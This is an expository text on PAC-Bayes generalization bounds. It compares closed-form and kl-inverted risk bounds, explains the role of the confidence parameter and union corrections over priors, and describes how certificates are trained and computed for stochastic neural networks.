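Researchers call the transfer of a PAC-Bayes guarantee to one fixed classifier derandomisation. Leblanc and Germain start from an identity that holds for any classifier h. Let a be the average share of Q that errs on inputs that h gets right, and b the average share that errs on inputs that h gets wrong. Then L(Q) = b·L(h) + a·(1 − L(h)), where L(h) is the risk of h, and solving for it gives

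L(h) = (L(Q) − a) / (b − a)

For a majority vote, b is at least one half and a is at least zero, which gives the factor of two again. Leblanc and Germain reduce this factor by using the actual voting weights. If three classifiers have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the vote errs only when the first one does, so b is at least 0.6 and the factor falls to 1.67. In general, they search for the most even division of the weights into two groups, since this determines the smallest possible majority.

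Their bound is sometimes much lower, but the resulting classifier can be worse. On Adult, a dataset of census records, their method gave a bound of 23.2 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for the factor-two method, with almost the same test error. On Cod-RNA, a dataset of RNA sequences, the bound fell from 40.2 to 24.7 percent, but test error rose from 12.0 to 23.6 percent. One likely reason is that the method tightens the bound by moving weight towards a few dominant classifiers, which loses much of the benefit of voting.

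Another approach draws one setting w from the posterior Q and keeps it. The proof is almost the same, but it replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of Q(w)/Q0(w) over Q, with the value of that logarithm at the drawn w. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses this approach to obtain single-draw versions of many PAC-Bayes bounds, including the one by Rivasplata and colleagues. In these versions, the failure probability δ covers both the draw of the sample and the draw of w. The bound certifies a single network, but the user cannot choose which one. The guarantee no longer holds if the user draws repeatedly until a good network turns up, or uses the posterior mean instead.

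A guarantee for the mean weights is easy to obtain if the loss is a convex function of the weights, because the loss at the mean is then at most the average loss. Neural networks do not have this property, and many earlier results for them rely on margins instead. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If it is large enough, small changes to the weights cannot alter the prediction.

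Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace margins with smoothness. They define the Jensen gap as the difference between the loss at the mean weights and the average loss over the posterior. One can compute this gap on the sample, but not on the whole distribution. Moving from the randomised classifier to the mean introduces an extra term, which is exactly the difference between the gap on the distribution and the gap on the sample. They bound this term for all Gaussian posteriors with a fixed spread whose means lie within a fixed distance of the origin. The bound depends on the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and is smaller where the outputs change slowly.

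The added terms vanish as the sample grows, whereas at least one margin-based bound contains a term that does not. A narrower posterior also reduces the Jensen gap, but it raises the KL divergence. The theorem's main limitation is that it requires a smooth loss. This excludes the zero-one loss, so the theorem does not bound the error rate directly. The comparisons with other bounds use linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. The experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, test a training penalty based on the theory.

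A held-out test bound is a simpler way to get a guarantee for one particular network. Lamb and colleagues instead restrict the weights to a finite set, so that the posterior can put all its probability on the one model they deploy.

### What δ means

The probability in the theorem is over the draw of the sample, as the notation in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) makes explicit. If 1,000 teams each drew their own sample and computed a bound at δ = 0.05, on average, at most 50 of the bounds would be false.

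Once the sample is drawn, the bound is either true or false, and δ is not the probability that it is false. Suppose a classifier is known from years of use to err 10 percent of the time but, very improbably, makes no errors on 200 new examples. With a KL divergence of zero and δ = 0.05, the quadratic bound is 6.3 percent. This bound is certainly false, because the true risk is 10 percent, although δ is still 0.05. Assigning a probability to the risk given this particular sample would require a prior belief about the risk, as in Bayesian statistics.

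For the same reason, δ does not account for selective reporting. If only the 100 teams with the lowest bounds published them, half of the published bounds could be false without contradicting the theorem.

The actual failure rate is often far below δ, because the proof is loose. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the Chernoff bound limits the probability of failure to δ/(2√n). With n = 30,000 and δ = 0.025, this limit is 1 in 13,856, while δ is 1 in 40. No such general improvement is known for posteriors chosen after seeing the data, so δ is still the figure to report.

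When p̂ is estimated from a limited number of weight draws rather than computed exactly, the estimate needs a second confidence parameter, and its failure probability is added to that of the bound.

### The cost of a smaller δ

The confidence parameter δ appears only inside a logarithm. Moving from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 makes the allowed failure probability 50 times smaller and adds log 50, or 3.9, to the numerator of K. Increasing the KL divergence by 3.9 would have the same effect.

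| n | KL divergence | Training error | Bound at δ = 0.05 | Bound at δ = 0.001 | Bound at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0119 | 0.0123 | 0.0129 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

With 60,000 examples, lowering the failure probability to one in a million raises the bound by only a tenth of a percentage point. With 100 examples, the same change adds more than 20 points, because the logarithm in K is divided by a much smaller n.

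### Choosing among priors and among posteriors

Suppose a researcher prepares C priors before seeing the sample, computes a bound with each, and reports the lowest. Each prior has its own Z, the random quantity to which the proof applies Markov's inequality, and each Z can exceed its threshold on a different set of samples. If every bound used the full δ, the probability that at least one failed could be as high as C·δ.

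The standard remedy is the union bound. Each prior receives a failure probability of δ/C, so the total is at most δ, and the logarithmic term becomes

log(2√n·C/δ) = log(2√n/δ) + log C

Averaging the C priors gives the same result. The average is itself a valid prior, and its density at any setting of the weights is at least 1/C times that of each individual prior. The posterior's KL divergence from the average is therefore at most log C more than its divergence from the closest individual prior.

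The shares need not be equal. A prior with a share s of the total failure probability adds log(1/s) to the numerator of the bound's complexity term, so a researcher can give larger shares to the priors that seem most promising. The list of priors can even be infinite if the shares add up to one. With shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the tenth prior adds log 1,024, or about 6.9.

Choosing among posteriors requires no adjustment to the confidence parameter, because Z does not depend on the posterior. A researcher can train a thousand posteriors from the same prior and report the one with the lowest bound.

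A training setting counts towards C if changing it changes the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven values for the spread of the prior. For priors learned from data, they also varied the learning rate (three values), momentum (two) and dropout (five) used to fit the prior. A full grid of these settings contains 210 priors, so C is 210 and log C is about 5.3. The learning rate and momentum used to train the posterior do not count. Trying several architectures does, because each needs its own prior.

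They left this correction out of their certificates, arguing that it would be negligible because even 42 million combinations would add only log(42,000,000)/30,000, or about 0.0006. This amount is added to K, and its effect on the risk bound can be several times larger. In the example with a bound of 2.87 percent, 42 million priors would raise it to 3.08 percent, while seven would raise it only to 2.89 percent. The correction is small for any realistic search at this sample size, but with 100 examples even 210 priors would raise the bound more than lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001.

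Lamb and colleagues count the bits needed to record which of C configurations they selected. This number is log₂ C, rounded up, so two options need one bit and five need three. Each bit adds log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence. The same rule applies to a judge made up of a fixed model and a written prompt. A prompt fixed before anyone sees the sample adds nothing to the divergence, while one chosen because it did well on the sample adds an amount that depends on the length of its description.

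## How the quadratic bound compares with other bounds from the same inequality

The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, kl(p̂||L(Q)) ≤ K, leads to a family of explicit risk bounds that all use the empirical risk p̂ and the complexity term K, and differ only in how they solve for L(Q). Most replace the binary kl with a simpler expression that is never larger. No bound in the family can be smaller than the one given by kl inversion. All of them, including the quadratic bound, hold whenever the inequality does, so one can compute several and report the smallest without any correction.

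### The square-root bound

The oldest member of the family uses Pinsker's inequality:

kl(p̂||p) ≥ 2(p − p̂)²

Comparing slopes proves it, as it did for the refined version. The left side has slope (p − p̂)/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, this is at least 4(p − p̂), the slope of the right side. Combining Pinsker's inequality with the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality gives 2(L(Q) − p̂)² ≤ K, and therefore

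L(Q) ≤ p̂ + √(K/2)

The penalty in the square-root bound does not depend on the training error, because Pinsker's inequality replaces the variance of a coin flip, p(1 − p), with its maximum of 1/4. This is correct only for a fair coin. At an error rate of 2 percent, the variance is about 13 times smaller. In the worked example with n = 30,000, δ = 0.025, a KL divergence of 30 and a training error of 2 percent, the square-root bound is 0.0457 and the quadratic bound is 0.0287. With no training errors, they are 0.0257 and 0.0026 respectively.

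Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, explain the difference by what each bound assumes about the loss. They ask which function best measures the gap between empirical risk and risk. If we know only that the loss has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², the best function is (p − p̂)²/(2σ²). Every loss between 0 and 1 meets this condition with σ² = 1/4, which gives 2(p − p̂)² and hence the square-root bound. If we also use the fact that the loss lies between 0 and 1, the best function is the binary kl.

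### The crossover at one quarter

The quadratic bound is not always the smaller of the two. Write s for the square-root bound, p̂ + √(K/2), and B for the quadratic bound. From its derivation, B is the number above p̂ that satisfies

(B − p̂)²/(2B) = K

The left side increases with B. If we put s in place of B, it becomes (K/2)/(2s), or K/(4s). When s is below 1/4, this is more than K, so s is larger than B. When s is above 1/4, it is less than K, so s is smaller than B. The two bounds coincide when

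p̂ + √(K/2) = 1/4

Both bounds are therefore always on the same side of 1/4. The quadratic bound is smaller exactly when its value is below 1/4, so computing either bound is enough to know which is smaller.

The quadratic and square-root bounds cross at K = 2(1/4 − p̂)², which is 0.125 for a training error of zero, 0.106 for 2 percent, 0.045 for 10 percent and 0.005 for 20 percent. At training errors of 25 percent or more, the square-root bound is always smaller. In the worked example, the quadratic bound is smaller up to a KL divergence of about 3,160.

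Papers often use the true risk to state when the quadratic bound is tighter than the square-root bound. García-Pérez and colleagues write that it is tighter "when and only when L(Q) < 1/4". Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give the same condition for the intermediate inequality L(Q) ≤ p̂ + √(2K·L(Q)), where it is correct because L(Q) still appears on the right. Once the inequality is solved for L(Q), the value of the quadratic bound must be below 1/4 instead. For example, if the true risk and training error are both 5 percent and K = 0.1, the square-root bound is 0.274 and the quadratic bound is 0.291, so the square-root bound is tighter even though the true risk is far below 1/4.

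The distinction matters in practice because a network can have a low risk and a loose certificate. The MNIST networks that García-Pérez and colleagues first trained with data-free priors had training errors of 17 to 30 percent. With their values of K, the square-root formula gives the smaller upper bound on the error rate for all of them.

### The λ-bound

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, start from the same intermediate inequality as the quadratic bound but remove the square root differently. For any λ > 0, √(2K·L(Q)) is at most λL(Q)/2 + K/λ. Substituting this and collecting the terms in L(Q) gives, for every λ between 0 and 2,

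L(Q) ≤ p̂/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2))

A small λ keeps the factor on the training error close to 1 but makes the factor on K large. In the worked example, λ = 1 gives 2p̂ + 2K, or 0.0426, and λ = 0.25 gives 0.0289. The bound holds for all values of λ at once because it follows by algebra from a single inequality that does not contain λ, so one can choose λ after seeing the data.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* describes the λ-bound as extremely tight and convenient in practice. At the best λ, it equals the quadratic bound. To see this, let B_λ be the value of the λ-bound. By construction,

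B_λ = p̂ + λB_λ/2 + K/λ ≥ p̂ + √(2K·B_λ)

so (B_λ − p̂)² ≥ 2K·B_λ. The quadratic bound B is the smallest number above p̂ with this property, which means that no λ can give a smaller value. The inequality above becomes an equality when λ/2 times B_λ equals K/λ, so the λ-bound reaches B at λ = √(2K/B). Inserting the formula for B gives

λ = 2/(1 + √(1 + 2p̂/K))

The minimiser is 1 when there are no training errors and falls as p̂ grows relative to K. In the worked example, the minimiser is 0.303 and the λ-bound is again 0.0287.

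Thiemann and colleagues introduced λ to make the bound easier to minimise. The kl-inverted bound is not convex in the posterior, but the λ-bound is convex in the posterior for a fixed λ and in λ for a fixed posterior. For a fixed λ, the best posterior multiplies the prior weight of each classifier by e^(−λk), where k is its number of training errors. If two classifiers have equal prior weight and make 5 and 10 errors, λ = 0.3 weights them about 4.5 to 1. Alternating between updating the posterior and updating λ lowers the bound at each step, but the bound is not convex in both together, so the procedure may stop at a local minimum. Thiemann and colleagues prove that it reaches the global minimum if the training losses vary little enough under the posterior. In their experiments there was only one minimum even when this condition failed.

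### Tolstikhin–Seldin and two newer closed forms

A third explicit bound appears in Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality* (2013), who credit it to McAllester:

L(Q) ≤ p̂ + 2K + √(2p̂K)

The Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is never smaller than the quadratic bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) point out in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* that it follows from the expanded quadratic formula by replacing √(2p̂K + K²) with the larger √(2p̂K) + K. The two bounds agree when p̂ is zero. The Tolstikhin–Seldin bound beats the square-root bound only when p̂ is below 1/4 and K is below (1 − 2√p̂)²/8. At a training error of 2 percent, it beats the square-root bound when K is below 0.064, while the quadratic bound does so when K is below 0.106.

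García-Pérez and colleagues proposed two closed forms in a 2025 preprint, which appeared in 2026 as *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026). The first, which they call the tighter refined Pinsker bound, is the quadratic formula with K(1 − p̂) in place of K:

L(Q) ≤ ( √(p̂ + K(1 − p̂)/2) + √(K(1 − p̂)/2) )²

The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound, their second form, has one K fewer than the original:

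L(Q) ≤ p̂ + K + √(2p̂K)

Both forms are at least as tight as the quadratic bound, because the first has a smaller K and the second has no K² term under the square root.

The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound rests on the inequality

kl(p̂||p) ≥ p − √(2p̂p − p̂²)  for p̂ < p

The inequality can be proved by comparing the slopes of its two sides, which are both zero at p = p̂. The left side has slope (1 − p̂)/(1 − p) − p̂/p, which is at least 1 − p̂/p. The right side has slope 1 − p̂/√(2p̂p − p̂²). The square root is at most p, because p² − 2p̂p + p̂² = (p − p̂)² ≥ 0, so this slope is at most 1 − p̂/p. Setting the right side equal to K and solving for p gives the bound.

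García-Pérez and colleagues present both forms as new, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had already proved the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound in a different way in 2023. They note that exchanging p̂ and K leaves the bound unchanged.

The two newer bounds, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound and the tighter refined Pinsker bound, correct different weaknesses of the quadratic bound. With no training errors, the quadratic bound and the tighter refined Pinsker bound are both 2K, about twice the kl-inverted value, while the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is K, which is almost equal to it. When K is small compared with p̂, the penalty is about √(2p̂K) for the quadratic bound and about √(2p̂(1 − p̂)K) for kl inversion. The tighter refined Pinsker bound includes the factor of 1 − p̂ that the quadratic and refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bounds omit. At a training error of 30 percent, omitting it raises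 the penalty by about a fifth.

García-Pérez and colleagues map which closed form is smallest for each combination of p̂ and K. Three are enough to cover every case: their own two and the square-root bound, which is best over the largest area. The boundaries follow from the formulas:

- The tighter refined Pinsker bound is smaller than the square-root bound when K is below (1 − 2p̂)⁴/(8(1 − p̂)²).
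- The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is smaller than the square-root bound when √K + √(2p̂) is below 1/√2, or about 0.707.
- The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is smaller than the tighter refined Pinsker bound when 2p̂² + 2p̂√(2p̂K) is below (1 − 2p̂)K.

For a training error of 2 percent and n = 30,000, the tighter refined Pinsker bound is best up to a KL divergence of about 24. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is best between about 24 and 7,700, and the square-root bound is best above 7,700. The middle range narrows as the training error grows and disappears at about 11 percent. Above that training error, the tighter refined Pinsker bound is best for small KL divergences and the square-root bound for large ones.

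### The values side by side

The table gives each bound for n = 30,000 and δ = 0.025. The first column of values is the worked example.

| Bound | p̂ = 0.02, KL = 30 | p̂ = 0, KL = 30 | p̂ = 0.3, KL = 30 | p̂ = 0.02, KL = 3,000 | p̂ = 0.3, KL = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 0.0457 | 0.0257 | 0.3257 | 0.244 | 0.524 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.0299 | 0.0026 | 0.3308 | 0.284 | 0.746 |
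| Quadratic, or λ-bound at the best λ | 0.0287 | 0.0026 | 0.3295 | 0.239 | 0.665 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | 0.0286 | 0.0026 | 0.3245 | 0.235 | 0.587 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.0286 | 0.0013 | 0.3294 | 0.184 | 0.646 |
| Kl inversion | 0.0280 | 0.0013 | 0.3239 | 0.151 | 0.521 |

In the worked example, the quadratic bound is 1.7 percentage points lower than the square-root bound. The newer forms lower the value by only another hundredth of a point, and kl inversion lowers it by about 0.06 points more. The choice among the later bounds matters much more when the divergence is large. With a training error of 2 percent and a divergence of 3,000, the quadratic bound exceeds the kl-inverted value by almost nine points, and the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound removes more than half of this excess.

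In the last column, the kl-inverted value is 0.521, close to one half, where Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact. The square-root bound is therefore within 0.003 of the kl-inverted value, while the quadratic bound is 0.14 above it.

Kl inversion takes a few lines of code and never gives a looser bound than the closed forms, so there is little reason to report a closed form as a final certificate. The closed forms are useful for seeing how a bound depends on its inputs, and for training, which needs an expression that is easy to differentiate.

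### Catoni's bounds

The proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality does not require the binary kl. It works for any function Δ(p̂, p) that is convex in its two arguments. Germain and colleagues proved this general theorem in 2009, and Foong and colleagues state it in the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

Δ(p̂, L(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q||Q0) + log(I/δ) ) / n

The number I depends on Δ and n. For a coin with bias r, we average exp(n·Δ(share of heads, r)) over the outcomes of n flips, and I is the largest such average over all r. For the binary kl, I is at most 2√n, which gives the usual K. A function that increases more steeply with the gap between p̂ and L(Q) makes the left side larger, but also makes I larger.

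Olivier Catoni's bounds, published in 2007, correspond to functions for which I is exactly 1. For a fixed number β > 0, the function is

C_β(p̂, p) = −log(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βp̂

Suppose a classifier with risk L makes k errors on n examples. The exponential of n·C_β is then e^(−βk) divided by (1 − L(1 − e^(−β)))^n. The average of e^(−βk) over samples is exactly this denominator, so the average of the ratio is 1. Solving for the risk gives

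L(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp(−βp̂ − K₀) ) / ( 1 − e^(−β) )

K₀ = ( KL(Q||Q0) + log(1/δ) ) / n

K₀ omits the log(2√n) term in the numerator of K, which is 5.8 at n = 30,000.

β must be fixed in advance, but its best value depends on p̂ and the divergence. In the worked example, the best β is about 0.32, which gives a bound of 0.0274, lower than the bound from kl inversion. But β = 0.1 gives 0.0328 and β = 1 gives 0.0331, both higher than the quadratic bound.

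Choosing the best β after seeing the data requires a correction, as choosing among priors does, because the bounds for different values of β can fail on different samples. No correction is needed for λ, because the λ-bound fails only if the single PAC-Bayes-kl inequality behind it fails.

Taking a union bound over a pre-specified list of β values solves this problem. With 20 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10, the correction adds log 20, or 3.0, to the numerator of K₀. In the worked example, the lowest of the 20 bounds is then at most 0.0279, still slightly below the kl-inverted value of 0.0280.

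Catoni's bound can also be made to hold for all β simultaneously. The binary kl equals the largest value of C_β over all β when p̂ is below p, so the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality implies C_β(p̂, L(Q)) ≤ K for every β at once. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use this to state a version of Catoni's bound with K in place of K₀. Minimising it over β gives exactly the kl-inverted value. Allowing any β therefore adds the log(2√n) term, and restricting β to a short list of values can add a smaller one.

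Their version also leads to a simpler bound. Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, we can replace the numerator with its exponent:

L(Q) ≤ (βp̂ + K) / (1 − e^(−β))

Like the λ-bound, this bound is a weighted sum of p̂ and K that holds for all values of its parameter, but it puts a smaller weight on p̂ for the same weight on K. When the weight on K is 2, the weight on p̂ is 1.39, compared with 2 in the λ-bound. In the worked example, the bound's minimum over β is 0.0282. No elementary formula gives the best β, but one more simplification leads to the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound.

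### A limit on every bound of this kind

The general theorem allows any convex function, but Foong and colleagues proved that no choice can improve much on the binary kl. For given values of p̂ and the KL divergence, no convex function gives a tighter bound than kl inversion with K₀ in place of K, that is, with log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n/δ). Catoni's bound reaches this limit if β is optimal for those inputs.

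Their proof uses convex duality, but the change of measure inequality from the derivation of the quadratic bound also gives the result. Fix a convex function Δ and two coins with biases p̂ and p. The KL divergence between the numbers of heads they show in n flips is n·kl(p̂||p). Apply change of measure to n·Δ(share of heads, p), with the coin of bias p as the prior and the coin of bias p̂ as the posterior. The average of this function under the posterior is then at most n·kl(p̂||p) + log I. By Jensen's inequality, the same average is at least n·Δ(p̂, p). Dividing by n gives

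Δ(p̂, p) ≤ kl(p̂||p) + (log I)/n

If any risk p satisfies kl(p̂||p) ≤ K₀, then by this inequality Δ(p̂, p) is at most K₀ + (log I)/n, which is the upper limit in the general theorem. The bound from Δ therefore cannot exclude any risk that kl inversion with K₀ permits.

In the worked example, the limit is 0.0274. Kl inversion gives 0.0280, so a different convex function could lower the bound by at most 0.0007. With a KL divergence of 3,000, the difference is about 0.0002, because the logarithmic term then hardly matters. Anyone can make this comparison for their own classifier to see how much a different convex function might help.

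The limit is not a proven bound, because the theorem requires Δ to be fixed before the data are drawn, and reaching the limit requires choosing Δ to suit the observed p̂ and divergence. If a fixed Δ reached the limit on every sample, that would settle the open question of whether the log(2√n) term is necessary.

When p̂ and the divergence vary from sample to sample, Foong and colleagues can only show that the average of any bound from the theorem is at least the average of the limit. They searched numerically for good functions, using a small neural network constrained to be convex, with n = 30 and δ = 0.1. In one test, samples had either a training error of 2 percent and a divergence of 1, or a training error of 5 percent and a divergence of 2, with equal probability. A single Catoni bound with β near 2 was almost optimal. In a second test, the training error was 30 percent with a divergence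 of 1, or 40 percent with a divergence of 50. No single β suited both cases, and kl inversion had a lower average than the best Catoni bound. The learned function had a lower average than either, close to that of the limit.

The theorem also implies that these bounds cannot always match the best held-out test bound, whichever convex function is used. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero and the limit becomes the Chernoff bound for a classifier fixed in advance. This bound is looser than the exact binomial calculation. For the weather forecaster with 38 errors in 100 days, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.50 with the Chernoff bound and 0.47 with the binomial calculation.

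The theorem does not cover bounds that use more information about the losses than their average. Tolstikhin and Seldin's main result is such a bound, which also uses the variance of each classifier's losses on the sample. They find that it can be much tighter than kl inversion when the variance is below about 0.7 times the average loss, except on very small samples. This helps with losses that take intermediate values, such as the absolute error in regression. Under zero-one loss, the variance of a classifier's loss is L(1 − L), which is almost equal to the risk L when errors are rare, so the variance adds almost no information.

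## Training on the bound and computing a certificate

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every posterior at once, so one can search for a posterior with a low bound and then certify it on the same examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues first train a network by gradient descent on an objective built from the quadratic bound, then compute its certificate by kl inversion.

### The posterior and its starting point

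The posterior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adjusts both, so there are twice as many parameters to learn as in ordinary training. The fully connected MNIST network has layers of 784, 600, 600 and 10 units, so it has about 836,000 weights and its posterior has about 1.7 million parameters.

A standard deviation σ must stay positive, but a gradient step could make it negative. Training therefore adjusts ρ instead and sets σ = log(1 + e^ρ), which is positive for every ρ.

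The posterior starts identical to the prior, so their KL divergence is initially zero. For a data-free prior, the means are small random numbers whose spread depends on how many inputs the layer has. All weights share one prior standard deviation, for which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.1. They found that larger values made training unstable, while smaller ones kept it from exploring the weight space.

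### A loss with a useful gradient

A tiny change to a network's weights almost never changes a predicted label. The error rate therefore has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train on the clipped and rescaled cross-entropy instead:

ℓ = −log( max(p_y, 10⁻⁵) ) / log(10⁵)

Here p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.009 when p_y is 0.9, 0.06 when it is 0.5, and 0.2 when it is 0.1. They report that clipping thresholds above 0.01 distorted the loss and made training worse.

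Writing p̂ₓ for the average of this loss over the examples and the posterior, the training objective is

f_quad(Q) = ( √(p̂ₓ + K/2) + √(K/2) )²

Apart from errors in estimating p̂ₓ, the final value of f_quad is a valid bound on the rescaled cross-entropy, but it bounds the error rate only loosely. When a network predicts the wrong label, it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.06. The error rate is therefore at most 16.6 times the average loss, and a bound of 2 percent on the loss guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 33 percent. A useful bound on the error rate has to be computed separately after training.

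*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2021) describes a method for training without a substitute loss. This is possible because the average error rate over the posterior varies smoothly with μ and σ, even though the error rate of a single network jumps as its weights change. The method samples the weights of every layer except the last. Given the output of those layers, the class scores are Gaussian, and with two classes a formula gives the probability of error. If the correct class scores 1 higher on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 1, that probability is 16 percent. With more classes, the method estimates it by sampling in a way that still provides a usable gradient.

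### One gradient step

Each training step uses a batch of 250 examples:

1. Draw a number V from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set each weight to W = μ + σV.
3. Compute the average loss of this network on the batch and the KL divergence from its closed form, and insert both into f_quad.
4. Use backpropagation to find how f_quad changes with W, then update μ and ρ.

The gradients for the last step are

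∇μ = ∂f/∂W + ∂f/∂μ

∇ρ = ∂f/∂W · V/(1 + e^(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ

The first term in each line comes from the loss and the second from the KL divergence. The factor V/(1 + e^(−ρ)) is the rate at which W changes with ρ.

The KL term pulls each posterior mean μ back towards its prior value μ0 in proportion to (μ − μ0)/σ0², where σ0 is the prior standard deviation. It also pulls the posterior standard deviation σ towards σ0, whereas the loss tends to push σ lower because noise in the weights makes predictions worse.

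The distribution of V does not depend on μ or σ, so the loss gradient from a single draw of V is correct on average. One backpropagation pass gives the gradients for both μ and ρ, and a step takes at most about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. With all 60,000 MNIST examples, 100 passes through the data take 24,000 steps.

The gradient estimate for f_quad is slightly biased because the noisy loss estimate goes inside a square root. Clerico and colleagues examined this bias for the kl-inverted bound, which is also non-linear in the loss. They drew 10,000 networks from each of two posteriors trained on MNIST. The slope of the bound changed by at most about 2 percent either way across the range containing most of the sampled losses, so the bias should be small. They report similar behaviour for the quadratic objective. The bias affects only which posterior training finds, and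 the certificate is valid for any posterior.

### Estimating the training error

The certificate requires p̂, which cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw m = 150,000 networks from the posterior and average their error rates on the n certification examples. With n = 30,000, this takes 4.5 billion predictions. Clerico and colleagues found the calculation so slow that they used 10,000 draws to compare training settings and 150,000 only for the final certificates.

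The sampled average, p̃, may be lower than p̂ by chance. A second confidence parameter, δ′ = 0.01, covers this risk. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws of the weights,

kl(p̃||p̂) ≤ log(2/δ′)/m

For p̃ = 0.02, this gives p̂ ≤ 0.0212 with 150,000 draws and p̂ ≤ 0.0249 with 10,000.

The allowance is larger than necessary because the inequality allows for draws that vary as much as coin flips, whereas each draw here is an error rate over thousands of examples, and these rates differ little. If their standard deviation were 0.2 percentage points, the standard error of the average over 150,000 draws would be about 0.0005 points, while the inequality allows 0.12 points.

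### The nested formula

Write kl⁻¹(q, c) for the largest p between q and 1 that satisfies kl(q||p) ≤ c. The published certificates are values of

L(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹( p̃, log(2/δ′)/m ), K )

The inner inversion gives an upper limit on the training error, and the outer one turns this limit into a bound on the risk. The nesting is valid because kl⁻¹ increases with its first argument, so replacing p̂ with an upper limit can only raise the result.

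Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, compute kl⁻¹ by bisection. This works because kl(q||p) increases from zero to infinity as p goes from q to 1. The method starts with the interval from q to 1 and evaluates the divergence at the midpoint. If the divergence is above c, the midpoint becomes the new upper end; otherwise, it becomes the new lower end. Twenty halvings narrow the interval to less than a millionth. Reporting the upper end prevents rounding from making the bound too low.

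In the earlier worked example, with δ = 0.025, K is 0.00132. If the sampled training error is 2 percent, the outer inversion starts from 0.0212. The first six midpoints, from 0.511 down to 0.036, are too high, the seventh, 0.029, is too low, and the search ends at 0.0295. With an exact training error of 2 percent it would end at 0.0280, so sampling adds 0.15 percentage points to the bound.

The published certificate is therefore not the value of the quadratic formula, which would be 0.0301 for the same inputs.

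Either step can fail, so the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − (δ + δ′) = 96.5 percent. García-Pérez and colleagues use the same sampling procedure but state a confidence of 97.5 percent, which accounts only for δ. More computing can reduce the part of the margin due to δ′, but only more data or a smaller divergence can reduce the part due to K.

Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for all posteriors at once, the sampling guarantee covers only one posterior at a time. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, compute certificates at several stages of training and keep the posterior with the lowest certificate. The PAC-Bayes part needs no correction for this choice, but the sampling part does, unless one draws fresh weights for the chosen posterior. The correction is small. Choosing among 600 posteriors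 adds log 600 ≈ 6.4 to log(2/δ′), which raises the sampling allowance at a 2 percent error rate from 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points.

### Why the training objective still matters

The training objective determines which posterior is certified. Every objective built from a bound has a gradient of the form a∇p̂ + b∇K. The ratio b/a sets the direction of each step, while scaling a and b together changes only its length. The ratio also determines how many training errors, or units of total loss if a substitute loss is used, one unit of KL divergence counts for.

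For the quadratic bound, as shown earlier, the exchange rate is B/(B − p̂), where B is the value of the bound. For kl inversion it is

1 / [ log(B/(1 − B)) − log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) ]

The table compares the exchange rates of four bounds. The first column of values uses the worked example, and the second uses the loss and divergence that García-Pérez and colleagues reached after training MNIST networks on the kl-inverted bound with data-free priors.

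| Bound | p̂ = 0.02, K = 0.00132 | p̂ = 0.058, K = 0.052 |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 9.7 | 1.55 |
| Quadratic | 3.3 | 1.40 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 3.2 | 1.05 |
| Kl inversion | 2.9 | 0.86 |

García-Pérez and colleagues argue that a closer approximation to kl inversion helps training mainly because it gets this ratio right, and less because its value is more accurate. By this standard, the quadratic objective overweights the KL term by 14 percent in the first column and about 60 percent in the second, so training stops too close to the prior.

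They also write that the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin objective produced a lower certificate for the error rate than training on kl inversion because it gives the KL term too little weight. The formulas do not support this explanation at the values in the table, where the refined objective's exchange rate is higher than that of kl inversion. The two objectives may instead have progressed at different speeds over the 100 epochs.

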